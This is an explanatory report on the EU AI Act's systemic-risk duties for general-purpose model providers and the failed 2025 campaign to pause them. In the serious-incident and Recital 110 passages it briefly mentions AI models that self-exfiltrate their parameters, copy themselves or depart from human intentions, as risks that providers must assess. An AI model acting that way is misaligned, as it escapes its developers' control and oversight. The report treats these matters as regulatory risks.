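# The EU AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models and the 2025 campaign to pause them

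## What the AI Act asks of the most capable models, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets safety requirements for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and places separate duties on companies that develop large, versatile AI models. It also applies to companies based outside the EU if they put their models or products on the EU market. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators around the world had mostly issued before it.

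The Act's strictest duties for AI models fall on the developers of the most capable ones. In mid-2025 company heads, founders and some governments campaigned for a two-year pause. The European Commission, the EU's executive, refused, and the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, on "high-risk" AI systems, which has its own rules and timetable. People in the 2025 debate often spoke of the two parts as if they were one.

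### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component, and it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

The rules for high-risk AI systems depend on what people use a system for. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A system used in one of these areas for a purpose not on the list is not high-risk under Annex III. AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk under Annex I.

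Before selling CV-sorting software for recruiters, one of the examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the maker must set up a risk management system, check the quality of its data, have the software keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act, the software also needs a conformity assessment (a formal check against the requirements), the CE mark used on toys and electrical goods, and an entry in an EU database.

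The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models cover models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The large language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is one example, since it can draft letters, translate and write code, and is used in software its developer never planned. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with ten times as many operations would not count if it could only transcribe speech, because that task is too narrow.

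Both sets of rules can apply to the same product. Suppose a software firm builds its CV sorter on another company's language model. The software firm must meet the high-risk duties for the finished tool, and the model's developer must meet the model duties, which would apply even if nobody used the model for hiring. A delay to the high-risk rules therefore helps the software firm but doesn't change the developer's model duties.

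Most AI falls under neither regime. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Some of the remainder are banned outright, and some face lighter transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes.

### Duties for every model provider

The model rules apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether paid or free. An employer that buys chatbot access for its staff is not a provider.

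Article 53 contains the basic tier of duties. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand this over when the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models) or a national authority asks for it;
- give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
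- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rightsholders reserve their works from data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The documentation must also include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Most of these duties involve recording information and passing it on, and none requires a provider to make its model safer.

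Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties and need not appoint a representative. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's parameters reveals little about its training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

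### The systemic-risk duties

A model with systemic risk is a general-purpose AI model that belongs to the most capable class. Its provider owes everything in Article 53 and then a second tier of duties. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once the model meets the test for that class, or once the provider knows that it will. Article 55 adds continuing duties:

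- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things and document how far they get.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, whether a risk stems from developing the model, from releasing it or from the ways people use it.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them promptly to the AI Office, together with possible corrective measures.
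- It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against intruders, theft and leaks.

The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, so applying the term to models takes some interpretation. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission applies this definition to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which it interprets as including "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control.

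Providers have to show that their methods are adequate, but Article 55 sets no score that a model must reach and no level of risk at which they must hold it back. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary and which providers can follow to show compliance. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run (the main training run, which builds the model's general abilities) and expects providers to keep assessing risk for as long as the model is in use.

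Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The value chain is the line of companies that build on a model and on one another's products. A fault in a model underneath thousands of products can appear in all of them at once, so it can harm many more people than a fault in a single CV sorter, which affects applicants to the firms that bought it.

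"High-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

The dangers that legislators had in mind appear in the recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and guide its interpretation. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists models that make it easier to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and models that copy themselves or depart from human intentions. It also lists interference with critical infrastructure, harmful bias and disinformation. The same duties cover all of these risks, so a provider has to decide what "assess and mitigate" means for each one.

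### Why the test counts arithmetic

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A processor performing a thousand trillion of these steps per second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such processors running at full capacity would take less than twelve days.

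The count, usually called training compute, is the total computing used for the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training that adapts the model), and generating synthetic training data.

Legislators started with compute for practical reasons. Researchers had observed that models trained with more compute tend to perform better, a pattern known as scaling laws. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. According to *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, developers reserve computing capacity before a large training run begins, so they can know before a model exists that it will cross the threshold. The full range of a model's abilities, however, may become clear only after release.

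In Recital 111, as worded on the European Commission's page, the legislators call compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describe the figure as an "initial threshold", which the EU should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a research paper, takes a similar position. It supports compute as an initial filter but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, and argues that some models above a threshold may raise little concern while some below it may be dangerous. Better algorithms also gradually reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold becomes less informative each year.

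The Act partly addresses these objections. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as the number of users, the quality of the training data and the tools the model can operate. The provider of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. To account for changes in algorithms, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary by delegated act, a measure that alters specified details of a law under a power granted in that law. The threshold is still 10^25 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026.

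The process starts with the provider's own estimate of the number, which is also difficult to check. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to verify the training runs that companies declare, let alone those they do not.

### The original timetable

An EU law's entry into force, application and enforcement are easy to confuse. The AI Act entered into force, and so became law, on 1 August 2024. Application is the day from which a particular duty binds the people it addresses. In practice, enforcement begins when an authority can investigate a breach and punish it. Journalists also mix up these terms. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* uses "enter into force" for 2 August 2025, a year and a day after the Act itself had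 done so.

The Act's provisions start to apply on different dates over three years. The table uses the original wording of Article 113, as shown on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page, and adds the deadline for older models from Article 111(3).

| Date of application | What began to apply under the original Act | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty to promote AI literacy among staff, and the bans on certain practices | Article 113(a) |
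| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, including the systemic-risk duties; governance rules; penalty rules, except fines on model providers | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act: high-risk systems under Annex III, transparency rules, and the Commission's powers to enforce the model duties, fines included | Article 113, general date |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I; deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Articles 113(c) and 111(3) |

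The amending law of July 2026 later moved the two high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

For the most capable models, the second and third rows matter most. Under Article 113(b), the chapter on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, except for Article 101, which sets the fines for their providers. Article 113(b) also left out the chapter with the Commission's powers of investigation, so those powers applied only from the general date a year later. A provider that put a new model on the market in September 2025 without doing its risk assessment would have been breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet have fined it.

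In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission lists the powers it gained in August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. During the year before, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them.

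Article 111(3) gives models that were on the market before August 2025 two extra years to comply, until August 2027. The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a product launched under a new name in 2026 may also have until August 2027 if it comes from the same run as one of these older models. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a product qualifies, since that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

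### Who makes, applies and interprets the rules

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but adopting it required the agreement of the co-legislators, which are the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of member state governments. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The two reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the final votes followed in March and May 2024. Amending the Act generally requires the same legislative procedure, but the co-legislators authorised the Commission to change some details itself, such as the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses.

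Once the Act was law, the Commission also became the sole enforcer of the model duties. The AI Office does this work but has no separate legal identity, so the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify for designation as a systemic-risk model. For high-risk systems, by contrast, national market surveillance authorities have the main responsibility.

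The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act and intends to enforce it. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The Commission nonetheless expects providers to assess systemic risks from the start of pre-training, often months before any release. The duty to notify can clearly arise that early, since Article 52 covers models that have yet to cross the threshold. The text is less clear on how much of Article 55 binds a provider at that stage, and a provider might want the Court's view on this.

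## The 2025 letters asking for a two-year pause

In June 2023, while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the AI Act, more than 150 executives signed an open letter urging lawmakers to pull back the planned restrictions. The signatories included the heads of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist (Fortune, 2023). Two years later the Act was in force and the dispute was about its deadlines. The AI Office was due to publish the Code of Practice in early May 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Companies were still waiting for it in June, and the duties for model providers were due to apply on 2 August.

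Governments asked for a delay first that summer, and companies followed. Their appeals differed on what should be delayed and for how long.

| Date in 2025 | Who asked | What they wanted to pause | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | The Czech government | Every part of the Act that did not yet apply | Two years |
| Late June | Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister | The rollout of the Act | Until common standards exist |
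| 26 June | CCIA Europe, a trade association | The Act's implementation, including the model rules due in August | Until all the missing guidance is in place |
| 30 June | About 30 founders and investors | The rollout of the Act | Until the law is clear |
| 3 July | The EU AI Champions Initiative | Duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models | Two years |

### Governments raise the idea

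Poland chaired the Council in the first half of 2025 and brought a "stop-the-clock" proposal to the telecoms ministers' meeting on 6 June. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported it the same day. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, reports that the ministers were split, though she dates the meeting to 5 June. Jan Kavalirek, the Czech deputy industry minister, argued that private companies needed more time because the requirements were so large and complex. Four weeks before the company heads' letter, he asked for a pause of the same length but wider scope. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, favoured simpler rules but opposed a halt: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

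Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the same meeting that the EU should not rule out postponing some parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready in time. This condition probably influenced the later letters, since it gave anyone who wanted a delay a reason to stress the missing standards and guidelines. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reported that by the start of July she had promised a decision by late August. The company heads who wrote on 3 July could reasonably think the question was still open.

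Ulf Kristersson was the first head of government to back a pause. He told the Swedish parliament that the Act was an example of "confusing" EU regulation because it would take effect without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* On 25 June, Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) reported that his office had since confirmed he would raise a pause with other EU leaders in Brussels that week.

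Taken literally, his complaint fits the high-risk rules better than the model rules. Harmonised standards are technical standards from European standards bodies, and a high-risk system that follows them is presumed to comply. The high-risk rules were not due until August 2026. For model providers, the document that mattered in the summer of 2025 was the Code of Practice. Another Swedish politician, Arba Kokalari, did attack the Code directly. Kokalari, a member of the European Parliament's working group on the Act, told a London conference on 12 June that the drafts were more complicated than the law and went beyond its scope. *Pause EU AI Act implementation and fix 'bad' code of practice* (Hersey, 2025) reports that she wanted to suspend the upcoming parts of the Act for that reason.

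American officials also pressed the EU, though it is hard to establish exactly what they asked for. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) lists the US government among those pressing the EU in the weeks before 3 July. Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions President Trump's criticism of the EU's AI rules. Neither account records an American government request for a delay of a particular length. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, said explicitly that it wanted one.

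### CCIA Europe and the founders

CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represents large, mainly American companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to Agence Europe. Google and Meta develop general-purpose models, so of the appeals for delay, this one was the most closely tied to companies facing the systemic-risk duties. The association had already written to the Commission in early June that the August deadline left too little time. On 26 June, as EU leaders gathered in Brussels, it urged them to instruct the Commission to change the timeline. It wanted the guidance finished first, followed by a "fair compliance window" of unspecified length.

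CCIA Europe also warned that a rushed rollout would endanger the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030. It did not estimate how much of that sum depended on the August duties. The share could be very small, because those duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and the safety of a few models.

Kristersson's remarks prompted the founders' letter. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health-technology company Kry, began drafting it within days, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), which published the letter on 30 June. Sifted counted close to 30 supporters, and a later count gave 33. They included Anton Osika of the AI coding company Lovable, Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia, the investor and podcaster Harry Stebbings, and Fredrik Hjelm of the electric-scooter company Voi.

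MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the request as a pause until the law is clear and identifies the late Code as the main grievance. Schildt and his co-signatories said they wanted a workable plan, not delay for its own sake. Some supporters went further in the press. Dom Hallas, head of the lobby group Startup Coalition, told Sifted that the Act's structure would burden AI startups. Finishing the Code would not resolve that criticism.

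### The letter of 3 July

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, launched at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Its "Stop the Clock" letter, hosted on its website, is addressed to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Virkkunen and two of their colleagues. The signatories urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before "key obligations" took effect. They wanted it to cover the general-purpose model rules due in August 2025 and the high-risk rules due in August 2026.

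The word "propose" matters because only the Parliament and the Council could adopt new dates. The letter appeared thirty days before the model duties were due to apply. In June, Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, had said that a change of dates would probably pass faster than a substantial revision.

The request was also broad. It did not distinguish between the basic duties of every model provider and the systemic-risk duties, so it would have postponed the copyright policy and training summary along with risk assessment and cybersecurity. The signatories gave the high-risk rules as an example ("e.g.") of what to pause, so the pause could have covered other parts of the Act too. Under the requested pause, the duties for new models would have started in August 2027 and the main high-risk duties in August 2028.

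The signatories wanted the two years for "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules". A stop-the-clock law in the strict sense would serve only the first purpose, because it delays the duties without changing them. The company heads wanted the extra time partly so that the EU could reconsider the duties in the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission was preparing. The possibility of different rules was a large part of what critics of the letter feared.

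The signatories asked for a pause without rejecting regulation itself. They called European guardrails an advantage and said they supported trustworthy AI under simpler rules. They mentioned the missing Code only in connection with the model duties and otherwise referred generally to guidelines and standards still in development.

Press counts of the signatories range from 44 to 50. SiliconANGLE, following the Financial Times, gave 44, and heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gave 46. DIGIT, a technology news site, gave 49, and Pinsent Masons gave 50. Much of the difference probably comes from names that arrived late. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 organisations soon after publication. A copy of the organiser's page from 14 July 2026 has 58 names, which cover those 50 organisations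 and eight more: the aerospace and defence association ASD, the Dutch Startup Association, Autone, Circus, CM.com, Freepik, Photoroom and TNG Technology Consulting. Six of the 58 people signed for associations or for the initiative itself, which leaves 52 companies.

The Commission rejected the request the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be no stop-the-clock, no grace period and no pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

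### What the signatories had at stake

Most of the companies on the 3 July list had little direct reason to worry about the systemic-risk duties, which apply to model providers. Carrefour runs supermarkets, Südzucker makes sugar, and Ravensburger makes puzzles and board games. They may use AI heavily, but that does not make them providers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are not on the list.

A few signatories develop models. Mistral, the French company whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed, develops language models, and Black Forest Labs develops image generators. Both could expect the basic duties in Article 53 to apply to them. Mistral also seems to be the only signatory that could realistically have faced the systemic-risk duties in 2025. The signatories gave no figure for Mistral's training compute, so readers cannot tell from the letter whether it had passed 10^25 FLOP.

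A two-year pause would have mattered less for the models Mistral had already released, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 already had until August 2027 to comply, the same date the pause would have set for new ones. It would have helped Mistral most with models released between those dates. For these, the company would have avoided two years of documentation and copyright duties and, for any model above the threshold, two years of notifying the Commission, testing for systemic risks and reporting incidents.

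Other signatories were worried about different parts of the Act. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, which makes software for online marketplaces, said his company was comfortable with 90% of it. In Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025), he describes two problems with the rest. A company that substantially modifies an AI system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties, but he said nobody could define a substantial modification. He also feared that regulators in 27 countries would interpret the Act differently. Both complaints are mainly about the rules for AI systems, not the duties for models.

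Stephanie Leonard, director of public affairs at the Dutch navigation company TomTom, raised a similar concern about missing AI standards and unclear rules for companies that use other developers' models, according to Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025). TomTom's co-founder Harold Goddijn signed both the founders' letter and the 3 July letter. Philips, which makes medical equipment, and Personio, which sells human-resources software, also had an interest in the high-risk rules, which can apply to medical devices and employment.

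A pause on the model duties could even have hurt companies like these. A software company with a high-risk product needs the information that model developers must supply under Article 53, whether or not its own deadline moves. The 3 July letter combined a delay to the high-risk deadline, which would have helped such a company, with a delay to the model duties, which would have kept it waiting for that information.

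Some people supported a pause because they wanted stricter rules. Oscar Höglund, co-founder of the music company Epidemic Sound, told Sifted that the Code risked watering down the copyright duties and that more time would allow better protection for artists. SiliconANGLE, by contrast, reported that many business chiefs feared being held liable for copyright infringement if they used language models. Both groups could support a pause, but they would have wanted to use it for opposite purposes.

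### Letters on the other side

Opponents of the campaign also wrote to the Commission. Most wrote about the content of the Code, and only their last letter was directly about delay.

The first letter came in March 2025 from politicians who had negotiated the Act: the Parliament's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, colleagues from other political groups, and the representative of the Spanish Council presidency. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei (2025) and his co-signatories objected that the draft Code confused the criteria for classifying a model as having systemic risk with the risks that its provider must then assess and reduce. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not reflect the Act. After a meeting with the AI Office, Benifei told Fortune (2025) that he saw room for improvement.

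On 25 June, more than 40 researchers and organisations wrote to von der Leyen, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes their warning that major model providers had "drastically scaled back transparency" and the rigour of their safety testing. According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, they asked for mandatory testing of systemic-risk models by outside experts, a procedure for emergency changes to the Code, and an expansion of the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole AI Office to 200. They estimated that most of the Code's obligations would affect between five and fifteen companies.

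Members of the Parliament intervened again in July as the Code neared publication. Benifei, McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak wrote a letter objecting to late changes to the text, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The letter against delay is dated 9 July, five days after the Commission refused the pause. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) gives 52 signatories, while Kroet's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025) reported over 50 organisations. The full text lists 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the consumer association BEUC, and nine individuals, most of them academics. 5Rights Foundation's copy, *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), notes that an earlier simplification package had weakened EU rules on corporate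 sustainability. The signatories feared that the coming digital omnibus would do the same to the AI Act, and they asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. They also complained that the Commission had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, through which the Act gives civil society a formal voice.

### Was the guidance too late?

The companies' main argument was about timing, and it can be laid out in four steps:

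1. The Act's wording is too general for companies to follow without further guidance. Model providers need the Code, and makers of high-risk systems need harmonised standards.
2. The guidance is late.
3. Companies should not have to meet duties before they know how, and they need some time to adapt once the guidance appears.
4. The EU should therefore postpone the duties.

Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, dispute the first step of the argument. Laura Caroli had advised Benifei in the Parliament, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that took part in drafting the Code. They point out that the duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, that companies had known the date since mid-2024, and that the Code is only one way of complying.

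This is right about the law, but it understates how hard the alternative was. Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Nemitz and Oueslati, who also wanted a strong Code, concede that a provider choosing another route must make an extensive effort to show that its methods are sufficient. A provider that wanted to comply properly on the first day had good reason to wait for the Code.

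The second step soon became out of date for the model duties. The drafters presented an overview of the final text on 3 July, the day of the company heads' letter, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July, leaving providers just over three weeks to prepare. The campaign had a better case on the high-risk rules, because the standards for them were still missing. The civil society signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible for the delay. Even if that is true, a small manufacturer that had no part in the delay still lacks a standard to follow.

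On fairness, Caroli and Uuk note that fines for model providers were a year away and say they expected the AI Office to start with dialogue. Zenner accepted much of the companies' complaint, and said that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. But he thought it would be worse for the EU to appear to give up its plans as soon as it met "a little bit of opposition". Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentioned a milder option, in which regulators would tolerate some delay while companies adjusted, with no change in the law. They had done this after two court rulings disrupted transfers of personal data out of the EU.

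The timing argument supports delaying the model duties by some months, long enough to read the Code and put it into practice, and the high-risk rules by longer, depending on when the standards arrive. It doesn't justify a two-year delay for both. The company heads could justify that only with their second purpose, simplification, which required them to claim that the rules themselves were bad.

### Were the rules unclear and overlapping?

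The 3 July signatories called EU regulations "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". They seem to reason that overlap adds cost and uncertainty without adding protection, that smaller companies can least afford it, and that making everyone comply with rules the EU was about to simplify would be wasteful. The last point has some force, since a company that built a compliance process in 2025 would pay twice if it had to rebuild it in 2027.

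However, their letter gives no example of two rules that overlap, and it mentions "detailed proposals" without describing them. Weber's point about substantial modification is the most specific complaint from any signatory, and guidance could resolve it without a pause. Helzer and Torres do give figures, citing the EU's own impact assessment for an initial cost of €300,000 to €400,000 to a small firm developing high-risk systems, plus €29,277 a year for each system. Those are large sums for a startup, but they relate to high-risk systems and don't measure the cost of the model duties.

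Another version of the argument, that member states would enforce the rules differently, is mistaken about the model duties. The Commission alone enforces them, so national divergence is much less likely than it is for high-risk systems, where it is a real possibility. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia warned that without a harmonised baseline each member state would interpret and enforce divergent rules, and SiliconANGLE reports that the founders had the same fear about the rules on general-purpose models.

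The researchers who wrote on 25 June had already made the opposite argument about small companies. They said a weaker Code "shifts the burden of AI Act compliance to startups", since a developer that tests and documents less leaves more work to the businesses downstream. Five days after their letter, Sifted quoted Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, as saying that large companies could probably afford to comply while startups might lack the resources. Both claims can be true, but of different duties. Elf's fits the high-risk rules, which can apply directly to a startup, while the researchers' fits the systemic-risk duties, which apply to a handful of developers whose customers include most startups.

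Nemitz and Oueslati were generally sceptical of companies that call a rule unworkable. They recalled that Google first claimed it could not handle requests under the EU's right to erasure, but now routinely removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. This one case doesn't prove that the AI Act's rules are well designed, but it is a reason to want more than a company's word that they are unworkable.

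### Would a pause help European companies compete?

The third argument was that Europe trails the United States and China in AI, that regulation is an important reason why, and that a pause would therefore help European companies catch up.

The first claim is widely accepted, although the campaign's supporters sometimes backed it with weak evidence. Helzer and Torres compare the 13.5% of EU enterprises that used AI in 2024 with the 98% of small American businesses that use at least one "AI-enabled tool". The two figures probably measure different things, because using a tool that contains some AI is a much looser criterion. No part of the AI Act applied in 2024, so its duties can't have caused the gap, although companies may have held back in anticipation of them.

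Mensch's own remarks weaken his support for the second claim. In an interview earlier in 2025, he argued that Europe's main problems were a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation, as Nemitz and Oueslati recount. Caroli and Uuk used this against him after he signed the letter. He could reply that regulation causes some of the fragmentation, which would fit Weber's complaint about 27 regulators, but that reply would again be about the high-risk rules.

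The third claim is the weakest when applied to the systemic-risk duties. Helzer and Torres themselves stress that the Act puts its heaviest burden on developers of general-purpose models and that most of these models are American. A pause would have relieved Mistral's largest competitors along with Mistral, so it is hard to see how it would have closed a gap between European and American developers.

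Weber offered a better reason for a European company to care. If American developers withheld their latest models from the EU to avoid its rules, businesses like his would have to use worse ones. That would hurt far more companies than the duties themselves would. How likely it was depended on how burdensome the duties were for the developers. Caroli and Uuk argue that the burden was modest, because many developers had already published safety frameworks and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched existing best practice. Meta had announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign the Code, but refusing to sign a voluntary code is a much smaller step than leaving a large market. Kroet (2025) reports in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that Google and others wanted only a grace period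 for complying with the Code.

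## Why the Commission said it could not stop the clock

On Friday 4 July 2025, the day after the company heads published their letter, a Bloomberg journalist asked at the Commission's midday briefing when it would decide on a pause. Thomas Regnier, the spokesperson for digital policy, immediately ruled one out. He explained that the deadlines were set in a law that the Commission had to enforce. The Commission therefore could not move the dates by itself, but it could propose a delay, as the company heads had asked.

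### The briefing of 4 July

In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), Regnier said the bans had applied since February, the model duties would follow in August, and the duties for "high risk models" (he meant high-risk systems) would start in August 2026. He said the co-legislators had adopted these deadlines and "there's very little we can do about it".

He then listed what the Commission could do within those limits, starting with the timing of the Code of Practice. A day earlier, a Commission spokesperson had said that the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, was considering the end of 2025 for this, according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025). When a journalist at the briefing asked what "implementing" a voluntary code meant, Regnier answered that the date from which signatories would commit to it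 was open for discussion.

The Commission could be flexible about when the Code would start because the Code is voluntary, but the duties themselves would still have applied from 2 August. A provider that waited until December to follow the Code would have spent four months under Articles 53 and 55 without the main tool for showing that it complied. By 10 July, when the Commission presented the final Code, the planned start was 2 August, according to Claims Journal's *EU Code of Practice to Help Form AI Rules* (2025).

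Regnier also mentioned a service desk to help companies comply and a simplification package later in the year, but he did not say whether the package could change any dates. Other spokespeople had left this open for weeks. On 26 May, according to Table.Briefings' *Commission on the AI Act* (2025), one replied that the model rules were due on 2 August as planned and that "all options" were open in the simplification package. Andrews received much the same answer in June.

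Regnier's refusal on 4 July covered August 2026 as well as August 2025. On 19 November, the Commission proposed giving companies until the end of 2027 to meet the high-risk duties, as The Portugal News (2025) reported. In his defence, Regnier had spoken in the present tense, and there was no proposal for a pause at the time. But journalists took him to be speaking about the future too. Foo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, reported that the rules would follow the agreed timeline, and IAPP wrote that he had "ended speculation" about a delay.

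### Which rules Virkkunen meant

A second journalist at the briefing asked Regnier about an interview Virkkunen had given to Politico that week. According to the journalist, Virkkunen had said that the standards would be ready in August, that the Commission would then decide whether to stop the clock, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The journalist added that the August date was wrong, because the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026.

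Regnier replied that he would "of course" confirm what Virkkunen had said, but that the standards would be ready when they were ready and he had no exact timeline. Asked again whether a decision on a pause would come the following month, in August, he did not say, although he had ruled out a pause a few minutes earlier.

Virkkunen was probably talking only about the high-risk rules, which would remove part of the contradiction. Pinsent Masons' summary of the interview links the August decision to those rules and to the progress of the standards. Regnier said at the briefing that the standards matter mainly for high-risk systems. He had also told Euronews (2025) in April that they were not mandatory but would make compliance much easier for providers of such systems. The timing also supports this reading, since a decision at the end of August would have come too late to stop the model duties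 from starting.

The two officials were therefore consistent on the model duties but not on the high-risk rules, because Regnier's refusal had also covered the August 2026 deadline. If the journalist was right about the standards, Virkkunen's condition implied a delay to the summer of 2027, since the standards would be finished in the summer of 2026 and companies would then need a year to adapt.

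Virkkunen's June remark to the telecoms ministers, that parts of the Act might be postponed if "standards and guidelines" were late, is harder to interpret, because the guidelines could have included the Code. The stop-the-clock idea Poland was promoting would have moved dates if tools such as the Code were not ready, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025). A minister listening to her could reasonably have thought that the August 2025 duties were among the parts that might be postponed.

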